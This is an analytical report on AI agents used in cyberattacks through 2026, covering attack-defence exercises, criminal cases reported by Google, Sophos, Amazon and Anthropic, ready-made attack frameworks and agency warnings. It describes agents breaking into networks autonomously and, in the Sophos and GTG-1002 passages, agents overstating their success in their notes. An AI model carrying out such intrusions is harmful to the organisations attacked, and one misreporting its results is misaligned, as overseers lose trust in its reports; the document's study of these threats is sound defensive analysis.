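These effects are large, but they don't measure the value of noticing an attack by itself, because the defenders also fixed weaknesses. They finished their first round of repairs on the test networks within 15 minutes, in contests that lasted an hour. A company that could safely repair its whole network in 15 minutes would presumably have done so before the attack. But changes to live systems can interrupt the business, so companies test them first and often put them off.

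The defenders also made mistakes. In the company exercise, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that better models will strengthen both sides, so tests of this kind should stay difficult as AI improves. That is reasonable when researchers give both agents equal freedom, but the two sides are less equal outside a test. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defence will struggle to keep pace (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the result, since they work for a company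 that sells security AI and one that sells cyber ranges.

No published test has yet put a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra against a staffed security team or a capable AI defender. AISI said in April that it planned simulated networks with monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy added the automated software but not the responders.

### Agents on real systems

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the breach did not involve Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy.

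Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. Agents may therefore not need the kind of original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy to succeed against many real targets. But Martin wrote in late September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes.

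## Criminal use from January to September 2026 and the time it saved

Criminals were already getting faster in 2025, when researchers knew of only a few who used agents. CrowdStrike's average breakout time fell to 29 minutes that year, and Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit dropped below zero. Both figures cover all attackers, so they can't show how much time agents save. Investigators can measure that only in cases where they can see what the agent did, and only a few of those became public between January and September 2026.

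### Faster attacks without AI

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't have to break in and often doesn't have to install anything, so they can start moving to other machines almost at once. If more intruders get in this way, the average breakout time falls even if nobody works faster. Suppose intruders with passwords take 20 minutes to spread and the others take 80. If the share with passwords grows from half to three-quarters, the average falls from 50 minutes to 35. We would need separate averages for each way of getting in to rule out this explanation.

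Ordinary software also speeds up attacks. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quoted Google as saying that script-based automation "has long been a staple" of attackers' operations. A script can try a stolen password on every machine within reach in seconds. An agent has to send each result to a model and wait for the reply, so it is usually slower at simple, repetitive work. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. An agent could take only a few steps in that time, so a script is the more likely explanation.

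The time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks has also shrunk, from weeks to days and sometimes hours, but the published figures measure it from different starting points. In the table below, the late 2025 figure comes from Google's data on cloud systems, as summarised in Particle News' *Exploit-Driven Hacks Overtake Credential Abuse in Cloud Breaches, Google Warns*. The two 2026 figures come from *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by Sophos, which sells security software.

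| What attackers exploited | Clock starts | Time until attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flaw in Mandiant's data, 2021–22 | Release of the fix | 32 days |
| Flaws used to install cryptocurrency miners, late 2025 | Public disclosure | Within 48 hours |
| A flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects programs to language models, 2026 | Public disclosure | Within 36 hours |
| A flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls phones' access to company systems, June 2026 | Publication of a working demonstration | Within 24 hours |

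The people who attacked Ivanti Sentry could copy somebody else's demonstration, so we can infer little from their 24 hours about how quickly they could have built an attack themselves. Sophos gave no evidence that AI wrote either of the 2026 exploits. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers can also scan the whole internet with an ordinary scanner as soon as they have a working attack.

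On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the time allowed for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason the window before exploitation was narrowing. Faster exploitation matters most where attackers get in mainly through software flaws. In the cloud intrusions Google investigated in the second half of 2025, attackers got in through software flaws 44.5% of the time and with credentials about 27% of the time.

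Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes one case with fairly direct evidence that criminals used AI to make an exploit. The criminals, who were prominent, planned to use it to attack many organisations at once. It targeted a zero-day flaw in a popular administration tool that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

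Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw and that conventional testing tools tend to miss it, but a careful human reviewer could have spotted it too. Google did not estimate how much time the criminals had saved. They were already established, so the case doesn't show that AI can help a beginner find zero-days.

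### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google did publish a time for another operation, between April and June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker was probably after money and had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, they used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to build a team of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed errors as they came up and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations and people, and the whole process took less than six hours.

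ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that the six hours covered planning and building the system as well as running it. Its opening sentence also includes the original break-in in that time, while SiliconANGLE describes the break-in as an earlier step. The attacker also had instruction files ready for the agents, and may have spent much longer than six hours writing them.

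For comparison, ITPro reported only that larger groups with more resources usually work at this speed and scale. Neither outlet gave a time for such a group, so the size of the saving is unknown. Most of it probably came from writing the scanner and fixing it whenever a target responded in an unexpected way, since an ordinary script can run a working scanner just as fast as an agent can. The agents cut that work by more than 90% if a programmer would have needed three days for it, but saved little if the programmer could have adapted an existing tool in an afternoon.

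According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Google said the techniques weren't new, but the agents combined them with notable speed and independence. Google doesn't describe what happened after the thousands of credentials were stolen, so their number isn't a count of intrusions. Some may have expired or given access to nothing of value, though criminals can test credentials automatically. Google separately found a server whose operators were using an AI-driven system to sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

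Stolen credentials also make later attacks faster. Someone who buys them can log in and start moving through the network within minutes, without using AI. An agent that steals credentials can therefore lower the average breakout time in intrusions it takes no part in, and incident responders would see no trace of its contribution.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an earlier case in which attackers used language models to help collect credentials. They got from a developer's own computer to full control of a cloud system in less than 72 hours. The report gives no comparison time for a skilled intruder without AI, who might have needed a week or only a day, so we can't tell whether AI saved time.

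It is also unclear how independent agents had become by September. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had seen no system both find zero-days and exploit them on real targets without human help. The narrower version fits the credential theft better, since people seem to have done little after starting it. The finding soon needed updating, because in November Google said Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) called the first such attack.

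John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He offered this as a working assumption, not a measurement. If he is right, averages for all attackers will increasingly reflect AI use, but its effect will become even harder to measure because there will be no attackers without AI to compare against.

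### Attack tools in days instead of weeks

Sophos has the most detailed public account of agents helping a criminal prepare an attack. In May 2026 it found a rogue device in a customer's network. About a dozen agents on the device were developing tools to get past security software. Each agent had a role, such as testing or documentation, and one, running Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules. The agents read published security research, turned its techniques into code and tested the code against security products from Sophos and CrowdStrike. They produced nearly 80 modules to try more than 70 techniques. The operator, whom Sophos tracks as STAC6994, later stole data and deployed ransomware.

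Sophos says the agents did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks by hand. It based this comparison on its own experience and did not time anyone. The comparison is plausible because much of the work consisted of changing a program slightly, testing it and trying again. Agents can run several of these rounds at once overnight, whereas a person has to sit through each one.

Even a large percentage cut in the time this stage takes shortens the whole attack by a much smaller percentage. In the famous attacks that Google DeepMind's researchers examined, preparing the malicious code took about 36% of the total time. If agents made that stage five times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole attack would take 29% less time. Most criminals also reuse their tools, so saving three weeks on tools used against ten victims comes to about two days per victim.

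Breakout time doesn't include this saving, because it starts when the intruder gets in. Faster tool-making may still matter, because attack tools become less useful once security companies learn to recognise them. A new detection rule protects customers for about as long as criminals need to build a replacement tool. If agents cut that from several weeks to a few days, the rule protects customers for only a few days, even though the attacks themselves are no faster.

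The agents also overstated their results here. Their notes recorded almost universal success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts found that the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos makes one of those products, so it had a reason to reach that conclusion. Still, the GTG-1002 operators had the same problem with Claude, and an agent in a test laboratory might plausibly count a program as undetected after a single trial. A person reviewed the work between rounds, which may be why the false reports didn't ruin the operation.

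Sophos also cited VoidLink, an attack framework that an agent built in six days, according to the telecoms company Verizon. That is fast for a large piece of software, but Sophos did not say how long people would have taken.

These cases are probably unusual. Sophos could describe STAC6994's agents only because the operator had left the whole development setup on a device that Sophos could examine. A finished program carries few reliable signs of who or what wrote it, and Sophos found no AI inside the malware that the operator deployed. Sophos thinks attackers use AI more often than any security company can prove.

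### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon published a case on 20 February 2026 that is evidence more about skill than about speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical abilities had compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The firewalls, which control traffic into and out of a network, were Fortinet's FortiGate models. The attacker used several commercial AI services at every phase of the attack.

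That is about 15 firewalls a day, a rate automated software could have managed years ago. The attacker did not need to exploit any flaw in the firewalls, since many organisations had protected them poorly. AI probably helped more before and after the firewalls were compromised, for example by writing the scripts and deciding what to do inside an unfamiliar network. The figure of 600 counts compromised firewalls, which give an attacker a foothold, rather than completed intrusions. Amazon did describe activity inside some of the victims' networks, including attempts to break into backup servers through known flaws.

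CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quoted CJ Moses, a senior Amazon security executive, as saying that the attacker did not persist against better defended targets and moved on to easier ones. Moses concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

The decision to move on is weak evidence of low skill on its own, because a skilled criminal with thousands of exposed devices to choose from might also have left rather than spend a week on a difficult one. Amazon's judgement of the attacker therefore depends on what else it saw. If Amazon is right, this is the best real case so far of AI letting someone with limited ability attack on a large scale. It is a stronger example than the 2025 extortion case, whose operator probably already knew a lot about hacking.

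The case also fits the experiments with people, in which agents did well on undefended puzzles but experienced testers sometimes had to redirect them on a larger network. An attacker who can't redirect an agent has to hope that the next target is easier. That often works in a campaign against hundreds of organisations, and it may be enough for a criminal who wants money. If the number of such attackers is growing, their lack of skill does little to protect an organisation with ordinary defences.

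Amazon did not report how many firewalls the attacker tried, or how a similar person would have done without AI, so weak passwords could explain most of the damage and AI little of it.

### Skill and orchestration in 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show whether unskilled attackers are becoming more dangerous in general. Guru and colleagues studied a much larger group, 832 accounts banned by Anthropic. They argued that orchestration, meaning how attackers get AI to link the steps of an attack together, has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

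The researchers chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK techniques. In the risk score, harm counted for up to 30 points, and the threat the user posed and the model's contribution counted for up to 35 each. Guru and colleagues added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a user who had built working malware would get a high score even if nobody had yet found a victim. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

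The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was making sophisticated operations easier, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. The models also improved during that year, and part of the risk score depends on what the model can do, so some of the increase might reflect better models used by much the same people.

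Most of the users were still preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. In the second half of the year, observations of tool development fell by 12%, while observations of account discovery, which usually takes place inside a victim's network, rose by 8.9%. These shifts are modest, and the study doesn't report how long the attackers' work took, so it doesn't show how much faster they worked.

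The researchers attribute GTG-1002's top score to its orchestration framework, largely by ruling out other explanations. Skill was only weakly linked to the rest of the score, and the link was similarly weak for the number of techniques a user employed. Removing skill from the score left the six highest-risk accounts in the same order. Whether people used a chat window or a coding agent made no difference either.

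ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not compare how well 832 users orchestrated their attacks. Lateral movement was the best predictor they found. Accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This fits the idea that the most dangerous users let AI act inside networks, but someone can ask for help with lateral movement without having built any framework.

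The way Anthropic finds accounts could also hide a link between skill and harm. If its investigators mostly notice users who are either very skilled or doing something very harmful, they will miss many unskilled users who look harmless. The unskilled users they do catch will then mostly be harmful ones, so skill and harm would look less related among the banned accounts than they are among attackers in general.

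Orchestration is also hard to contrast with skill, because attackers needed skill to build a framework like GTG-1002's, at least until ready-made frameworks spread in the autumn of 2026. Guru and colleagues had mainly shown that the number of hacking techniques an AI user knew was a poor predictor of how dangerous that user was.

Anthropic went further in a September 2026 report, which CyberScoop summarised as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The report's cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026 and included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and break-ins linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion. Anthropic found that people often oversaw attacks instead of carrying them out by hand, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns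 targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The claim about lone criminals is probably too broad. A spy who needs the secrets of one particular ministry can't move on to an easier target, as Amazon's attacker did. Criminals and state hackers may now use much the same methods against ordinary companies, but skill should remain an advantage longest at well-defended targets, which are often the ones states care about. People who oversee an attack may also still have the skill to carry it out. The GTG-1002 operators mostly oversaw Claude, but they could judge its findings.

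AI companies also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one Chinese-linked espionage group in Google's September report used a tool for switching between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company would see only some of the group's requests, so it might rate the user as low-risk.

### Familiar attacks at a higher speed

Sophos was more cautious than Anthropic. It concluded that AI was shortening attacks but not creating new types of attack, though it called the evidence for new types "limited rather than absent". Intruders still had to get in, move through the network and take data out, and each step still left traces. Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose Unit 42 team investigates break-ins, looked at 750 incidents and blamed weak login protection, poor monitoring and badly configured systems more than AI. If so, most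 organisations need to apply the defences they already know about and don't yet need to redesign them. The case of Amazon's attacker, who gave up on better defended networks, supports this view.

Sophos and Palo Alto Networks sell those existing defences, so they benefit from concluding that the defences still work. CrowdStrike, Google and Amazon also sell security products or services, but they may gain more from alarming figures about speed. Google, Amazon and Sophos nevertheless agree on the main point, that criminals are using AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

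Sophos and Anthropic disagree about how much of the work AI does in cyberattacks. Sophos described GTG-1002 as an anomaly and said nobody had confirmed fully autonomous intrusion campaigns at scale. It cited another security company, GuidePoint, which thought fears of autonomous "ransom-bots" were overstated and that less mature criminals still used AI in rudimentary ways. Anthropic reported in September that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. The disagreement may be partly because Sophos can easily miss an agent's part in an attack, while Anthropic investigates only suspicious users and so will find many who use AI heavily, even if they are rare among criminals.

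Criminals also disagree about AI. On the forums that Sophos monitors, some were buying access to commercial models, and one known recruiter was looking for a specialist in writing prompts. Others dismissed AI or worried that it would take away paid work in writing malware. This worry suggests that some criminals expect AI to replace skilled labour, which is an assumption behind the argument that attacks will increase. But the complaints are not evidence that anyone has lost work, and sellers also mention AI in advertisements to make old tools look modern.

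Some criminals also use AI to press victims for payment, as the extortionist of 2025 did. In one case Sophos investigated, extortionists from the DragonForce ransomware group sent their victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data and the legal trouble it could cause. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote the analysis. Reading stolen files to find the most damaging ones used to take days, so using AI for this could let a gang handle more victims at once. Sophos did not report whether the victim paid.

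Even if the attacks are all familiar, only some defences work equally well against faster ones. A second login check blocks someone using a stolen password just as well whether that's a person or an agent, but monitoring only helps if somebody acts on the alarm in time. Sophos gave the example of a company whose AI tools take minutes to recommend how to contain an intruder, but whose rules for changing its systems allow 48 hours to carry out the recommendation. An operation as fast as the credential theft that Google described would end 42 hours before that deadline, even if the company noticed it in the first minute.

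## The spread of ready-made attack frameworks, October to December 2026

The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 built its own software for directing Claude, and Klein called that software the hardest part of the system. A year later, anyone could download similar software, because developers had published several attack frameworks for authorised testing. In the autumn of 2026, agencies in at least five countries warned that attackers were using these frameworks.

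Anthropic's prediction about less experienced groups depended on ready-made attack frameworks spreading, but people who can't direct an agent or check its results would still gain much less from downloading a framework.

### What a framework supplies

The Swiss NCSC's advisory *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (24 November 2026) says that the agents in these frameworks search for weaknesses, choose suitable tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step by themselves. Operators control CyberStrikeAI, one of the best-known frameworks, from a web page. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) explains that the software splits a broad objective into tasks, shares them among agents and adjusts a tool's settings when an attempt fails.

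The attacker also needs access to a language model. According to the British NCSC, attackers use cheap open models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of another framework, ARTEX, and found that most used Chinese models, especially the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family. Yu and colleagues found that a model from that family helped experienced testers a great deal, but the agent never reached the internal network by itself. So at least some attackers this autumn were relying on models that still worked better with a capable person guiding them, rather than on anything like GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy.

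Developers have tried to withdraw the frameworks, with little success. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub, a site for sharing code, soon after attackers began abusing it. ThreatBook, which acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the free version in November, also because of abuse. But people who already had copies could keep using them. One attacker that Microsoft was tracking replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified copy of ARTEX, renamed "Hounded".

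Three operations against organisations in Japan show how differently attackers use AI. TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, analysed servers that the attackers had left exposed, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarised the findings:

- In October 2026, one operation used CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents. It tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence.
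- In August and September, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making. In one intrusion, the attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, commercial records and email data.
- An experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

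The experienced operator gave AI the smallest role. That fits the idea that frameworks matter most to people who lack established methods, but three operations are too few to show a pattern. TrendAI also did not report how skilled the CyberStrikeAI user was. The 19 organisations can't all be counted as victims, because a framework can confirm a weakness without anyone going on to steal data.

The uniform reports may matter more than the number of agents. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims themselves, whereas a framework that gathers evidence for each finding does part of that checking for its user. However, Peng and colleagues found that frameworks sometimes accept a false result.

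TrendAI could study these operations because the attackers left their servers open. The FBI's analysis of ARTEX also relied on copies it could inspect. Investigators are therefore likely to see more of careless operators than of those who hide their equipment well, which could make framework users look less skilled than they are.

### What the agencies reported

Britain's NCSC warned on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen AI-assisted attacks rise in several sectors since September. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, including misconfigured systems, services with a default login or none, and passwords and keys that programmers had left in shared code. Some incidents took internet-facing services offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold.

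Martin reported that the NCSC found the frameworks' tools provide nothing new to "the typical threat actor", but also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the uplift comes from how the frameworks use familiar tools. The NCSC thought that, compared with a person working without one, a framework works faster, searches more exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run at scale. For example, a human intruder might check only the ten most likely places for a forgotten key, while an agent can check every place.

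The comparison with a typical attacker also leaves out newcomers. A framework could greatly help someone who had never broken into a network, even if it offered nothing new to an established criminal. The NCSC did not estimate how many newcomers there were.

Italy's national incident response team published a bulletin the same week. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the team had itself observed campaigns in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The agents ran in parallel, adapted within seconds and combined software flaws with stolen passwords and configuration mistakes. This is good evidence of scale, because the team saw the break-ins directly. It is weaker evidence of what the agents added, since criminals with a working exploit and an ordinary scanner have also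 compromised many systems in a few hours. The agents' ability to combine different kinds of weakness is better evidence that they did something a scanner couldn't.

The FBI warned in its November alert that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. Attackers had also reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. The Commission's prominence doesn't make it a hard target in every respect, because a large institution runs many systems and an attacker may need only one that nobody has maintained.

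Five agencies named ARTEX in warnings during the autumn:

| Agency | Frameworks and agents named |
|---|---|
| UK NCSC | ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix, Darkmoon |
| Swiss NCSC | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI |
| CSIRT Italia | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, DeepSeek Harness |
| FBI | ARTEX |
| CERT-In (India) | ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI |

These agencies exchange information, so five warnings aren't five independent discoveries.

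### The changing Swiss count

On 24 November, the Swiss agency announced the country's first confirmed attacks using agents and said that every one it knew of had succeeded. Two days later, its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of five had succeeded. Nobody explained why the count had changed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Swiss cyber chief* that three of the five had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers. Attackers got into two of those three but caused no major outages.

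It soon changed again. On 2 December, Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), citing SRF, reported ten institutions attacked and only three successful attacks:

| Target | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| Financial companies | 2 | 0 |
| IT service provider | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institution | 1 | 1 |

The number of attacks doubled while successes fell from four to three, which can't happen if both counts cover the same kinds of victim. The most likely explanation is that the December count left out the small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily in November. Attacks on infrastructure operators would then have risen from three, two of them successful, to ten, three of them successful. The agency has not confirmed this, and in any case the numbers are too small and the reporting too selective to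 give a reliable success rate.

One victim, the university in Lugano, identified itself. In mid-November, attackers exploited a flaw in software for creating forms and took data on about 8,000 users. The university's operational director, Alan Valnegri, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and used the flaw. The system logs showed that the intruder had opened all the files at the same time, which suggested automation. But an ordinary script can also search a network and open many files at once. A script would be a less likely explanation if the intruder had also changed its approach during the attack.

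The Swiss agency also reported that the number of attack agents accessible over the internet, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News took this to mean the number of available tools, but the agency's wording could also refer to running copies that can be found by scanning the internet. Neither number is a count of attacks, and some of the copies presumably belong to legitimate testers. The increase still suggests that the tools were spreading quickly.

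Swiss experts disagreed about how severe the attacks would become. Raphael Reischuk, co-founder of the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, expected a larger wave and thought companies were underestimating the danger. Schütz saw attacks getting faster and more intense but did not expect an "apocalypse".

### From days to hours in India

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, said that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact "from days to a few hours" in a campaign against Indian financial companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). This was the most direct claim about how long whole attacks take.

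Time to final impact is a more useful measure than time to the start of lateral movement, because it includes the work that harms the victim. If a typical attack had taken three days and now took six hours, defenders would have a twelfth of the time to respond. But CERT-In did not say which earlier attacks it used for comparison, or whether they were equally complicated. It also noted that some operations ran many agents in parallel for hours or days, so not every attack with agents was quick.

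The Indian cases also matter for the argument that a lack of technical skill isn't what limits criminals. An extortionist has to persuade a victim to pay, but CERT-In described attackers who altered business records or approvals so that legitimate payment systems sent out the money without the victim's agreement. A separate government body, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, reported "multi-crore" losses, or at least tens of millions of rupees.

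CERT-In did not say how much of the fraud the agents carried out. Understanding a company's approval process may have been the hardest part, and people might have done it. The attackers also still had to receive the money and avoid arrest. CERT-In found evidence of attack frameworks across business, government and universities in a separate investigation, so the frameworks may not have been involved in every unauthorised payment.

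### Google's case of an attack without a person

On 16 November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. According to Otto, no human took part in any stage of the intrusion.

The attackers had built a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". It monitors widely used software for security fixes, identifies the flaw each one corrects, then writes an exploit and uses it automatically. Some of its agents run on leading commercial models and others on models that the attackers hosted themselves.

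Google's evidence included the system's code, scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, and a server holding victims' data. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code and an instruction on where to enter the keys for the AI services were in Russian. Google therefore attributed the attack to Russian speakers, but did not name a group or a state.

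The code shows that the system was designed to run unattended, and the data on the server suggest that at least some attacks worked. It is harder to establish that nobody intervened in a particular intrusion, because a person who watched the system and occasionally restarted it might leave few traces. Google and its incident responders at Mandiant had more evidence than the public has seen, so their judgement deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it.

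"Without a person" also refers only to the intrusion. People built the system, supplied the keys and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. GTG-1002's operators had much the same tasks, with the large difference that they also had to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, which this system made by itself.

The case comes close to contradicting the British NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Whether it does depends on what counts as "advanced". Turning a fix into a working exploit used to take specialist knowledge, which supports calling the attack advanced. But public websites are easier to reach than a company's internal network, and criminals have long exploited website flaws in bulk. In this case, one of the attackers' scripts deleted backdoors that rival criminals had left on the same servers. An automated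 system that broke into a well-defended company and stole a specific secret would contradict the forecast more clearly, but no public case shows this.

Google also saw attackers use two free frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. It found a China-linked group building its own framework, probably for espionage, which suggests that the free ones don't yet meet all of a state's needs.

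### Broken exploits and zero-day counts

On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

Models made it easy to produce something that looked like an exploit, and many people apparently published the result without making it work. These failed exploits resemble the false completions that troubled GTG-1002, except that they were public. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of danger. Some of the people who published them may have been researchers or people seeking attention who never attacked anyone.

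A large batch of exploits can still be dangerous when many of them fail, because attackers need only one that works and can test hundreds automatically on their own machines. If 5% of 300 exploits worked, attackers would have 15 to choose from. Defenders may have to examine many worthless exploits to find the ones that threaten them.

Google's figures for zero-days are more alarming at first sight:

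| Period | Exploited zero-days per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 on average |
| Earlier in 2026 | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the August figure. If zero-days appeared independently at an average rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But they don't appear independently, because one group may use several in a single attack and one investigation may uncover them all. A single month picked out because it was high is also weaker evidence than a sustained rise.

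Even if the increase is real, these counts alone aren't enough to attribute it to AI. They include every zero-day that Google knew attackers were exploiting, regardless of how the attackers found it, and Otto reported no estimate of AI's share. Defenders were also using AI to examine software, and software makers were issuing a record number of fixes. This closer inspection probably uncovered some attacks that would have gone unnoticed in 2025.

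The exploit_agent case doesn't explain the increase either. That system starts from a fix, so the vendor already knows about the flaw and it is no longer a zero-day. The surge in framework use that the British NCSC described also began in September, after the August peak. AI may well have helped find some of the 22 flaws, since Google had already reported one zero-day exploit that it was confident a model had helped to develop. But the counts can't show whether AI's contribution was large or very small.

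### Three servers in 13 minutes

Microsoft published the most detailed timings from a real intrusion with one of these frameworks. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which it published on 1 December, describes an attack on an unnamed internet service provider. The intruder entered through a web application that the provider had built for itself.

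The operation was querying subscribers' records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers, about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, it had placed web shells on three neighbouring servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server through its website. When the company's network blocked direct connections to the outside, the operation built a route through another machine within minutes.

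The 13 minutes cover only part of the attack. They begin with the first recovered command on a server the intruder could already control, and leave out finding the company, studying the application and any other preparation. If earlier commands left no trace, the real interval was longer. The attack also continued after the 13 minutes. Microsoft put the time from the framework's first recorded contact to containment at a few hours.

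The nearest comparison is breakout time. Microsoft's 13 minutes is well below CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for 2025, but far above its 27-second record. However, breakout time ends when lateral movement starts, while Microsoft's figure includes finishing the work on three servers. The second and third servers probably took little extra effort, since the operation reused the route it had found to the first.

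Data theft, movement to other servers and work on the outside connection overlapped, which may be more informative than the total. One person typing commands would normally do these one after another. A team could do them at the same time, but each member would need to know what the others had found.

Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised servers were communicating with an address that also hosted the framework's control page. This is stronger evidence than the attack's speed, which a script could also explain, but it doesn't show which actions the agents chose. Microsoft said it couldn't tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work, and ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) noted that the company did not call the operation fully autonomous. Decipher wrote that the operation set up its alternative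 route "autonomously", which Microsoft's evidence doesn't establish.

The pattern of errors suggests an agent. After a failure, the operation usually changed one thing, such as an account, a route or a setting, and tried again. A skilled person also learns from failures, but would rarely keep up so many small corrections across several tasks at once. Microsoft saw the same behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities.

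### Speed at the expense of stealth

Frameworks gain some of their speed by being less stealthy. A search that tries everything sends far more requests than a careful intruder would, and many fail in ways security software can recognise. The British NCSC considers this activity easy to detect. Google similarly found that attackers were giving up stealth for speed and leaving obvious traces even when they succeeded.

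This seems to conflict with the Italian team's finding that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, but a thousand login attempts from an unfamiliar address are suspicious even if each one looks unremarkable. The team advised defenders to consider where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. An organisation that examines requests only one at a time could miss an attack that would be obvious from the whole pattern.

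This trade-off makes sense for an attacker with hundreds of possible victims, because being caught by one company matters little if the next is already under attack. It makes less sense for a spy who wants to stay in one ministry's network for months, which may be one reason the China-linked group was building its own system.

Noise also helps defenders only if somebody responds in time. At the internet provider, the intruder was querying subscribers' data after seven minutes. A security team that investigated every alarm within half an hour would have been too late to stop this, although it might have saved other systems. Organisations with a forgotten password on an exposed server are probably also less likely than most to have anyone monitoring their systems at night.

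The advantage may not last, because the NCSC warned that future frameworks could give priority to stealth. This would presumably make attacks slower, but an agent, unlike a human attacker, doesn't get bored or need to be paid while it waits between attempts. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that even strong models are still weak at stealth.

### Neglected basics or a lower bar

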